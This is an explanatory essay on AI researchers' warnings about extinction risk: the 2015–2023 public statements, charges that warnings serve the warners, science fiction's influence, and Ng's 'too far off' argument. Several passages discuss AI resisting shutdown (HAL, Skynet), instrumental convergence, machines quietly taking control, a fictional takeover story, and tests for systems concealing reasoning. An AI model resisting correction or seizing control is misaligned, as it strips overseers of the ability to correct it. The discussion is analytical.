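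From 2015 onwards, researchers could also sign public statements on AI. The Future of Life Institute organised the first three in the table below, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, organised the last. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who are pioneers of deep learning, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who in 2023 headed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic respectively.

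| Text | Some of the signatories | What they asked for | What they did not ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter from the Puerto Rico meeting, January 2015 | Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Any limit on research; the letter does not mention extinction |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Russell, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis | Planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact; no cutting corners on safety in a race | A pause, a ban or a body to enforce the principles |
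| Pause letter, March 2023 | Russell, Bengio, Musk | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | A permanent halt, or an end to other AI research |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Any particular measure |

The texts of 2015 and 2017 were easy to sign. LeCun, who has dismissed fears of extinction for years, signed both. The organisers of the 2017 meeting kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported, which ruled out any that would have stopped someone's work. The participants' only agreement about how capable AI might become was to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits.

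In the spring of 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander compared what prominent researchers, both sceptics and believers, were saying about AI risk and found that they wanted nearly the same thing. Krakovna (2015) summarises his findings for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Both groups thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research, though the believers stressed the first point and the sceptics the second. Krakovna found this agreement encouraging. It also suggests why the subject had become safe to discuss, since a researcher could now call the risk serious without implying that anyone, including the researcher, should stop working.

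In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop some of their work, but all three signed the extinction statement two months later. The statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, quotes the statement in order to dispute it. The three executives may have had honest objections to a pause, such as a belief that rivals would ignore it. But clearly many more researchers and executives agree that extinction is possible than agree on what to do about it.

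*AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), lists prominent signatories of both 2023 texts together, which hides this difference. The review also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. By then, the phrase was respectable for researchers to use.

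### A duty to warn

Respectability made it easier to speak, but some researchers would say they had to speak anyway. Wiener felt this as early as 1948, when he wrote in *Cybernetics* that the founders of the new science stood in a moral position that was "to say the least, not very comfortable", because they were handing it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima" (reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). He did not think they could suppress the technology. He thought the best they could do was to make sure the public understood where the work was leading, and to keep their own efforts well away from war and exploitation.

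Wiener returned to the matter in 1960. He argued that science develops so slowly that scientists live to see only a small part of what their work leads to, and have to imagine the rest as well as they can. They may believe that some knowledge is always better than none, but it doesn't follow that people should use every new power as fast as possible.

The case for a duty to disclose risks is roughly that the people who build a technology usually learn of its dangers before anyone else, and outsiders cannot easily check for themselves. The builders also help create the danger, and the people exposed to it have not agreed to the exposure, so the builders owe them at least the information. Berg and his colleagues seem to have reasoned similarly when they published their 1974 letter.

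Critics of the surveys object that knowing how to build an AI system doesn't tell anyone what it will do to civilisation. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions from AI researchers, but a much weaker reason for them to keep quiet about what they do know. An engineer who can't say whether a bridge will fall can still report that nobody has calculated the load. Similarly, AI researchers can report that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system do what its designers intend.

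A duty to inform the public can favour reassurance as well as alarm. The AAAI panellists took their social responsibility seriously too, and concluded that they should reassure people. The duty requires an honest report, and in 2009 most of them thought the risk was low.

It is hard to say how many researchers feel such a duty. Most of Field's participants thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone can be concerned and say nothing. Researchers who do feel a duty to warn can also keep working after they have warned the public, if they feel that the decision now belongs to voters and governments. Wiener thought scientists should also avoid the most dangerous applications.

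### The charge that warnings serve the warners

Critics have a less generous explanation. Bareis and colleagues accuse influential figures of "strategic opportunism", arguing that alarming claims about AI bring them attention, political power and venture capital. Their list of such figures oddly includes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has publicly ridiculed the fear of extinction, alongside Altman and Bostrom. The accusation is more convincing as several separate charges, because they involve different people and need different replies.

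**Advertising.** A product that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful. An executive who warns of extinction therefore tells investors and customers that the company has, or will soon have, the most powerful technology in the world. This boast is more believable than ordinary marketing because it sounds like a confession. It also does little harm to current sales as long as the danger lies in a future model.

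This theory does not explain why companies would advertise AI's power by warning that it could kill everyone. A promise to cure cancer makes AI sound just as impressive and is much less likely to frighten customers or legislators. The theory also cannot explain where the warnings came from, since Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI product to sell. At most, it explains why some executives found it convenient to repeat an existing warning.

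Skilled AI engineers are scarce, and some worry about existential risk. A laboratory that talks about extinction can present itself as the responsible place to work and hire people who would otherwise stay away. Academics and non-profits can benefit too, because a frightening problem attracts donors. Stuart Russell, for instance, founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on making AI beneficial.

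However, they have much less at stake than a company does, and Russell was already co-author of the field's leading textbook when he began warning about existential risk. The recruitment theory also assumes that many capable engineers are sincerely worried, since warnings would not otherwise attract them to a laboratory, so it gives reason to doubt the laboratory's motives but not the engineers'.

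In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. A large company can spread the cost of licences, audits and lawyers over more revenue than a start-up can, and developers who release their models free of charge may have no revenue at all. A licensing rule could therefore protect OpenAI from competitors even if it were proposed out of sincere concern for safety. Richards and colleagues write that restricting the open release of AI models makes sense to someone who fears an AI spreading out of human control, but could hinder efforts to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

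But someone who issues a warning can't control which rules follow from it. Bareis and colleagues recount that the Center for AI Safety went on to help draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of AI models and made large companies legally liable. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly every start-up. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Helping to draft this bill would have been an odd step for the Center if it had organised the 2023 statement to obtain rules that favoured incumbents. Altman had signed the statement and asked for regulation, but OpenAI opposed the bill, which would have bound it. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as a preference for federal rules, but a critic could fairly say that Altman found it easier to support regulation in general than to support a specific bill.

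**Distraction from present harms.** This version does not assume a selfish motive, although some critics add one. Richards and colleagues, three academics in Montreal and a vice president at Google, argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a focus on superintelligence takes time away from surveillance, disinformation and workers' livelihoods. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. By that reasoning, any chance of an infinitely bad outcome, however small, outweighs every ordinary concern. Yet humanity spends relatively little on preventing a large asteroid strike, which it knows could destroy it, because the event is so unlikely. Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk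 to stop, but they deny that the risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

Comparing AI to an asteroid strike works only for people who already think that extinction from AI is extremely unlikely. The median estimate among researchers in the AI Impacts surveys is 5% or 10%, far higher than anyone's estimate for a fatal asteroid this century. At 5%, an ordinary expected-value calculation is enough to justify attention to the risk, without assuming infinite stakes.

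It's also unclear whether attention to extinction takes attention away from other issues. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) points out that talk of extinction could make people more interested in AI's effects generally, which would also help work on present harms. He cites two preliminary studies. Grunewald (2023) found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics, the field that studies present harms, rose substantially in the months after the 2023 letters. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety were more willing to support action on present harms. Grunewald's result is weak evidence about cause, because the public was discovering ChatGPT in the same months and interest in all aspects of AI was growing. Friedrich's experiment is better evidence about cause, but what people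 say in an experiment may not predict how a legislature spends its time. Researchers themselves do not appear distracted, since few in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry.

Häggström, who says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, adds that the complaint is oddly one-sided. AI ethicists often ask safety researchers to be quieter, but he found few cases of safety researchers asking the same of ethicists.

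Even if the charge of self-interest is true, it doesn't show that the warning is false. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to keep regulators at a distance, but that had no bearing on whether recombinant bacteria could cause an epidemic. Motives do matter when people have to take a claim largely on trust, as they did with the extinction statement, which contained no argument and relied on the names of its signatories. A reader who learns that some of the signatories stood to profit should give their names less weight. The same goes for people who play the risk down, including a vice president at Google, whose employer might prefer to avoid strict regulation.

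### How to tell sincere warnings from strategic ones

One kind of evidence that would help separate the two is what a person said before having anything to gain. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He may already have been thinking about starting a laboratory, but the post is hard to reconcile with the idea that he invented the danger to sell a product.

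What people say in private is even better evidence of what they believe. Respondents to AI Impacts' anonymous survey got no publicity for their answers, yet many rated the risk as substantial. If warnings were mainly a commercial strategy that employees had absorbed, industry researchers should be more likely than academics to give them. In Field's small sample, industry researchers were if anything slightly more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Neither result reveals much about executives. Their internal messages and conversations with investors would be better evidence, and would quickly expose a chief executive who warned legislators of extinction but told investors that the risk was negligible. Good's 1998 note is about as strong as private evidence can be, since he told almost nobody what he thought.

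Sacrifice is the best evidence that a warning about existential risk is sincere. Researchers who give up a salary or shares to speak, as some did in 2026, are probably not doing it for the money. The same goes for a company that delays a profitable product because of the risk, or supports a rule that would burden it more than its rivals. Outsiders still have to check that the sacrifice was real, because a company can claim it delayed a product out of caution when the product was just behind schedule.

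The absence of a sacrifice is much weaker evidence of what someone believes. Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers would refuse to halt all AI research, and infer that these researchers must recognise, "at some level", that extinction is a distant likelihood. They offer this as a possible reason why most researchers are still in the field. But people often keep doing things they sincerely believe are dangerous. Hinton continued his work in 2015 despite predicting political terror, and it would be strange to conclude from this that he didn't really expect it.

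## How science fiction shapes the discussion

Most people who hear an AI researcher warn of extinction have already seen something similar in a film, and so has the researcher, so even a sincere warning can sound as if it came from one. Some critics infer that researchers got their fears from novels and films, while others dismiss the fears because they resemble fiction. Asking researchers is an obvious way to find out what they take from fiction.

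### What AI researchers read and watch

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. Their pilot study, *What AI Researchers Read* (Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, 2022), combines the interviews with existing evidence. They found that literature plays a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and modelling the futures the research might lead to.

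Science fiction seems to have only a modest effect on the research itself. In a summary of the study, *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022), one interviewee who worked on network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* hadn't given his team its ideas but had made them think about a cooler interface. Another, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave. Dillon warns that inventions copied straight from fiction are very rare, and that the famous examples are often wrong. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a technical magazine, not in a story, as people often claim. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, did spend six months trying to make the space elevator from Clarke's fiction a reality, but he failed.

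Fiction seems to matter more for who enters the field and how they get on in it. One interviewee was drawn to cognitive robotics largely by Isaac Asimov's stories, and wanted to be a real-life version of their heroine, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. A major British AI centre named two of its communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that such shared reading keeps some people out, especially if the favourite books are mostly by white British and American men. Interviewees also talked about *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, which sometimes influenced them. They had to know these stories to talk to the public, if only to explain why their own work was nothing like them.

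When discussing ethics, one researcher said that Andrei Tarkovsky's films had helped them think about minds in ways the philosophical literature had not, and another said that *Madame Bovary* had helped to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Interviewees imagining the societies that AI might bring about mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars and Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably alongside far more intelligent machines. They also mentioned the Bloomsbury group as a model for life without work.

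Twenty interviews can show that these influences exist, but not how common they are. People who agree to discuss how their reading affected their work will probably report some effect, and they may misremember what came first. The interviews also had no comparison group, and a love of science fiction is common among scientists in other fields. In *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022), 93% of 239 astronomers and space scientists at a British conference said they liked or loved it. The survey did not collect their reasons. One possibility raised in the report is that astronomy and science fiction simply appeal to the same people, which could equally be true of AI. Dillon calls for larger studies to test the six categories.

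None of the six roles is about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Ethical thinking and modelling futures come closest, but Dillon's examples of these are mostly thoughtful or hopeful works, and none is about machines exterminating people. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that fiction is part of the culture of AI laboratories, but very weak evidence that it made anybody afraid.

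Fiction may even do more to make people want to build AI than to make them fear it. According to the computer scientist Hector Levesque, AI is about getting computers to act "the way they do in the movies". McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, wonders whether Levesque was joking and decides that he seems quite serious. When UnHerd asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, why so many people who work on AI also fear it, he answered that they were living out the science fiction they grew up with. Someone raised on *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Star Trek* naturally wants to make AI real, he thought, and "it just seems like your destiny". Two of his three examples are about machines that try to destroy or enslave humanity, but that evidently doesn't stop people from wanting to build AI. This is only Lanier's impression of his colleagues, but it fits the interviewee who wanted to be Susan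 Calvin.

### Asimov, HAL, the singularity and the Terminator

Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people, unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two. Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers, so he gave his robots safeguards, like any other machine, and based his plots on how the safeguards go wrong. In "Runaround", an engineer on Mercury casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. The robot was expensive, so its manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the need for self-protection balance each other, and the robot runs in circles while the men who need the selenium come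 closer to death. One of them then puts himself in danger so that the First Law overrides the other two.

Asimov gave a wide audience the idea that a sensible instruction can produce behaviour nobody wanted, well before Wiener wrote about the bottle factory or Bostrom about paperclips. In a later story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy exterminate no one, but they quietly take control of humanity for its own good because the First Law seems to require it.

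However, Asimov assumed the hardest part was already done, with the laws built into his robots' brains so that they cannot break them. Today's developers train AI systems on examples and cannot guarantee that a system will follow any rule. No one can yet specify "harm" precisely enough for a machine to apply it everywhere. People who propose the Three Laws as a solution to alignment have mistaken the premise of the stories for an engineering result. The stories also make it easy to picture a dangerous AI with a metal body, although software with network access could do plenty of damage without one.

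In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film that Stanley Kubrick wrote with Clarke, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Kubrick took advice from Minsky and from Good, who had published his paper on ultraintelligent machines in 1965, so in this case the ideas passed from researchers to film-makers. HAL reports a fault that does not exist, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

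In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL resists being switched off because it has a job to finish. This is a good illustration of instrumental convergence, decades before Bostrom named the idea. Clarke's novel of the same title contains an even better guess. In it, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, and the results are far too complicated for anybody to understand in detail. Networks on that scale arrived later than Clarke supposed, but the developers of today's large networks understand them only in part.

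Viewers tend to remember HAL's calm voice, and how it pleads and says it is afraid as the last astronaut shuts it down. The scene suggests that a machine has to be conscious, or break down in some way, before it becomes dangerous. Bostrom's argument requires neither, only a capable planner with the wrong goal. The astronaut also manages to stop HAL by climbing into its memory room and removing the modules by hand, which would be much harder if the system had copies in several data centres.

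Vernor Vinge was a computer scientist as well as a novelist, and Dillon notes that his novella *True Names* influenced people who worked in virtual reality. His best-known contribution to the discussion of AI is an essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge credited the argument to Good but thought Good had not followed it to its most disturbing conclusion, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He listed physical extinction among the possible results and doubted that rules like Asimov's would help, since a machine bound by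 strict rules would be less capable than one without them.

The term "singularity" stuck, but its meaning shifted. In his critical survey *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba describes the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence in an "irreversible but benevolent co-evolution" (Grba, 2025). That fits what Ray Kurzweil later promised in his books, but it fits Vinge's essay poorly, because there the outcome could be very bad. Both meanings suggest one sudden event that will happen whatever anyone does. A researcher who pictures the future this way may see little point in changing what they work on, and people waiting for a single date can easily overlook a gradual loss of control.

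In *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, the United States puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet starts a nuclear war to stop them. The sequel explains the attack as self-preservation, although the films have a reputation for being about a machine that hates people. The premise is therefore closer to the argument from instrumental convergence than many researchers admit. The operators' mistake of taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons is also realistic, and Wiener had warned about it in 1960.

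The rest of the story is much less useful. Skynet becomes dangerous the moment it becomes self-aware, which suggests that self-awareness is what makes an AI dangerous. It then hunts the survivors with armed metal skeletons, and by 2029 the human resistance has nearly beaten it, which is why it sends a killer back in time. A system that could outplan all of humanity would be unlikely to choose a method that left armed survivors to fight it. The films therefore exaggerate how human an AI's motives and body would be, as well as humanity's chances against it.

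The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting and the pause letter, has struggled to separate its work from these films. Its team recalls in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* (Hilden) that the Terminator appeared in every article about its early work on AI risk. Journalists needed something that readers would recognise, but a reader who sees the Terminator above the headline is likely to think that the Institute is worried about humanoid killer robots.

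### "That is science fiction" as an argument

People who dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction seldom set out their reasoning. They seem to argue that intelligent machines wiping out humanity is a stock plot of science fiction, that such plots are not evidence because writers invent them to entertain, and that nobody therefore needs to take the idea seriously. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, either that ideas found in fiction are likely to be false or that the people who believe this one have no source for it except fiction.

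Scientists as well as novelists raised early concerns about superintelligent machines. Turing discussed machines taking control in a 1951 radio broadcast, Wiener published his warning in the journal *Science*, and Good's paper appeared in a volume on advances in computing. Few of their peers took any notice, but Bareis and colleagues are still wrong to write that these concerns were "once confined to science fiction". Prospect's *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality* (2017) makes the same mistake when it places the fear of superintelligence purely in that realm until recently.

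As for whether ideas found in fiction are likely to be false, Bayes' rule gives a simple way to check. On learning that writers have used an idea, a reader should multiply the odds that it is true by

P(writers use it, if true) / P(writers use it, if false).

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Karel Čapek's play about a robot revolt, *R.U.R.*, premiered in 1921. Neither writer could have known whether a computer would ever be able to turn on its makers. Writers would have produced such stories whether or not computers could ever do this, because they are good stories, so their existence should barely change a reader's opinion of the risk. H. G. Wells wrote about an invasion from Mars and later, in a 1914 novel, about atomic bombs, three decades before anyone built one. Knowing that Wells had described both would not have helped a reader tell which danger was real.

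Fiction that draws on expert advice is a partial exception. Good took the loss-of-control argument seriously enough to help Kubrick with a film about it, which is some evidence for the argument. But it is evidence only because it shows what Good thought, and his paper shows that better than the film does.

In a 2003 talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, coined the term *generalization from fictional evidence* for drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected for a story. He had noticed that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people very often mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov. They usually knew that the films were made up. But a person who starts from Skynet and corrects for the obvious nonsense may still end up with a picture of AI based on Skynet, and may never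 consider possibilities that would make a dull film.

Stories also mislead readers about probability. Each detail an author adds makes a story more vivid but less likely to happen as told. If a plot has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole plot has about a 35% chance of happening. Readers tend to find a detailed account more likely because it is easier to imagine.

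This counts against vivid accounts of doom, including Yudkowsky's own. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and one of its three parts is a story about an invented AI called Sable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. A story can legitimately illustrate an argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares do offer one. But readers who are convinced because they can picture Sable taking over have made the mistake that Yudkowsky described in 2003. It would also be a mistake to reject the argument because the story of Sable is unlikely. Any single route to disaster is unlikely when told in detail, just as a weak chess player may be almost certain to lose even though any particular way of losing is unlikely.

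Comforting stories about AI are no better as evidence than frightening ones. According to Nautilus, Jeff Bezos names as a favourite Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs called Minds look after everyone. Banks had no more evidence that superhuman machines would be kind than James Cameron had that they would start a nuclear war. The assumption that a few brave people will win in the end also comes from fiction, and it is probably harder to notice because it seems like common sense. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) brought film-makers and AI researchers together to develop new and more forward-looking stories. Such stories might well widen what people imagine, but they would not be evidence of how AI will behave.

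The complaint about fiction is more reasonable when it is about researchers' testimony. If researchers give extinction a 5% chance only because they watched *The Terminator* as teenagers, their estimates are weak evidence about AI. Grace found that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, and films may be part of the reason. AI Impacts did not ask its survey respondents where their estimates came from. Even if the source was films, that would be a reason to give the surveys less weight, but it would not change how strong Wiener's and Good's arguments are.

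### Why researchers dismissed the outsiders

Many intelligent people have found "that is science fiction" a sufficient reason to dismiss existential risk, even though it is a weak argument. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, used to assume that his colleagues had good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Krueger explains in *Facing AI extinction* that AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment by 2012, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks instead, such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers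 themselves often didn't know the arguments.

This fits Selman's memory of how researchers received the early warnings, and the gaps that Field found in their knowledge of AI safety. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the AAAI panellists had studied the question and were still sceptical, and reading Russell's essay hardly changed the views of Field's participants. People also generally find it easier to believe that their opponents haven't read the arguments than that they have read them and disagree. This may apply to Krueger, who is an advocate. He has since founded a non-profit on the risks of AI, and his recent essay is titled *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026).

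Researchers also had a reputation to protect. The Prospect article, which followed the 2017 meeting at Asilomar, asked whether talk of superintelligence that sounds "like science fiction more than science" might discredit work on the social effects of existing AI. The fear was reasonable, because the field had lost credibility more than once by promising too much. The article expressed doubt that human-level AI would come soon but argued that people worried about superintelligence should still have a place in the discussion, partly because some of the most impressive recent results had come from people with very high expectations of AI. It also noted that most AI researchers were reluctant to speculate about such matters at all.

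Krueger mentions another, better reason for dismissing the concern. Critics call it unscientific because no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. Although researchers can't test that final outcome, they can test parts of the argument, such as whether a system resists correction or conceals what it is doing. Calling the concern unscientific at least gives them a reason to run those tests, while calling it science fiction usually ends the discussion.

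In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. Much like "science fiction" elsewhere, the word "narratives" classes the claim as something one doesn't have to refute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) objects that this gets the logic of safety backwards. Huw Price is a philosopher who used to direct research at two Cambridge centres that study such risks, so he isn't neutral either, but his point is general. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

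Price illustrates this with other cases where the standard of proof depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

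Price suggests commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude comparison for AI, and regards that rate as an upper bound on the acceptable risk to the species. The comparison is loose because airline risk is measured per flight and AI has no obvious equivalent, but the precise figure hardly matters. A sceptic who is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction still accepts a 1% chance that it will, about the chance the engineers gave of losing a shuttle. The 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys is 500,000 times Price's limit. To set the risk aside responsibly, a sceptic would have to be far more certain than almost anyone is about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had gathered the expertise to justify such certainty.

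Price's principle doesn't answer everything in the editorial. In the excerpt in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, *Nature* also argues that talk of extinction encourages investment in AI firms and lets a homogeneous group of executives dominate the discussion. Someone could accept Price's low bar and still think this is happening. Even with a low bar, people can invent any number of catastrophes, so somebody who wants one taken seriously has to give a reason to think it more probable than the rest. Price relies on leading researchers such as Russell having given reasons, which distinguishes their warnings from a film.

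### The case that fiction does shape expert claims

Grba would find it harder to separate the warnings from the films. He argues that Asimov, Clarke, Gibson and others inspired generations of scientists and engineers, and that the popularity of certain ideas in fiction gave them undeserved credibility. Some universities teach AI through science fiction. On his account, the idea of runaway machine intelligence passed from the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, to Good, and then to Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, becoming more like a religion along the way. He suggests that replacing "superintelligence" with "magic" in many such accounts would not change their meaning. He also quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence, these speculations would "remain in the realm of science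 fiction" and could not be a basis for policy.

Grba is right that fiction and research influence each other, and to his credit he criticizes promises as harshly as warnings, including executives' claims that AI will "solve" climate change or the world economy. But most of his evidence consists of resemblances, and two people can have the same idea independently. In the chain he describes, a mathematician and a statistician had the idea before the novelist did. He also suggests, with little support, that a taste for science fiction may signal insensitivity to the real world.

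Grba's best objections to the case for existential risk do not depend on fiction. He complains that Bostrom describes what a superintelligent system might do without explaining how one would emerge. This is unfair, because Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence. Grba's stronger objection is that nobody knows whether a computer can reproduce human intelligence. He also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but this overlooks instrumental convergence, the argument that such a system would seek control as a means to its goal.

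Futurism quotes the journalist Alex Reisner as saying that in discussions of AI "science fiction often defeats science". His examples are reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe chatbots as "unfaithful" or "dishonest". These words do encourage people to think of a chatbot as a character. But researchers use "unfaithful" as a technical term for when the reasoning a model writes out does not match how it reached its answer, and they can measure how often that happens. The vocabulary may well have come from everyday talk about people, or even from films, but that does not make the measurements fictional.

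Fiction plausibly affects which dangers researchers think of first and what words they use for them. It is much less clear that it affects how likely they think those dangers are. If anything, the interviews and Lanier's remark suggest that fiction affects researchers' ambition, and a researcher who has wanted to build a thinking machine since childhood has a strong reason to keep trying.

### A risk that is easy to mention and easy to set aside

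Most people know science fiction films in which machines turn on humans, so AI researchers rarely have to explain the idea. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) describes interviews with 22 people who attended a Go match between a human and a machine. Most of them talked about science fiction films when asked what the term "AI" brought to mind. This familiarity makes it easier for a researcher to raise the subject of extinction, but also for a colleague to change the subject with a joke about Skynet.

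Jeffrey Bardzell (2021), who studies human-computer interaction, found that the books he read to learn about AI usually combined explanations of data and search methods with a "horror story" in which AI took people's jobs, enslaved them or killed them. He found the tone of these passages guilty, dismissive, thoughtful or defensive, sometimes in combination. Many authors left the final judgement to the reader and recommended learning more about AI, which he calls "a bewildering non-answer". This approach lets an author acknowledge the risk and then continue with the rest of the book.

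That is one reader's impression, Krueger is one researcher describing his colleagues, and the Go study is about spectators. None of this evidence measures whether researchers who associate extinction with films are less likely to act on the risk. A simple experiment could test this by giving researchers the same argument with and without a reference to *The Terminator* and seeing whether they rate it differently.

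Fiction also can't explain why the discussion changed. *2001* and *The Terminator* were as familiar to the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 as to the people who signed the extinction statement in 2023. In between, machines had learned to recognise images, play Go and write fluent prose. It seems that people who called the risk "science fiction" often meant that the technology was too far off to worry about, and that this objection became less convincing as the technology improved.

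## The argument that strong AI is too far off to restrict present research

Researchers who dismissed extinction from AI as science fiction usually had a better argument available, which is that strong AI is too far away for its dangers to give anyone a reason to change what they work on now. This argument from distance lets a researcher agree that AI could one day kill everyone and still carry on as before. People who use it seldom set it out in full, but it needs four premises:

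1. Strong AI is many decades away.
2. The danger comes only with strong AI.
3. Present research neither brings strong AI closer nor determines what it will be like.
4. Precautions can wait until strong AI is closer.

Most people who make this argument defend their estimate of when strong AI will arrive, but not the assumption that a distant date makes restrictions unnecessary. A researcher could be right that strong AI is 80 years away and still be wrong to ignore the risk. A weaker system might cause the same harm sooner, today's research might determine how dangerous strong AI will be, or the precautions might take 90 years to develop.

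### Who has made the argument

Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel of 2008–09, gave the best-known version of this argument in early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years Mars might have colonists, and some of them might be dying of pollution, but nobody can do anything useful about that today. Because evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off, he said, "I don't know how to productively work on that". A year later, Fortune (2016) quoted him telling a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He didn't object to other people starting committees on it, but he didn't want to be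 on one. He added "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" in an answer on the website Quora, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*

Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars covers nearly the whole argument. Mars can't be crowded before people live there, nothing anyone does on Earth today makes it more crowded, and the colonists will have plenty of time to deal with the problem themselves. On technical grounds, he also saw no realistic path from the software his colleagues were writing to anything that would turn against people, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Baidu's translation systems had processed far more Chinese and English than any person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction as much.

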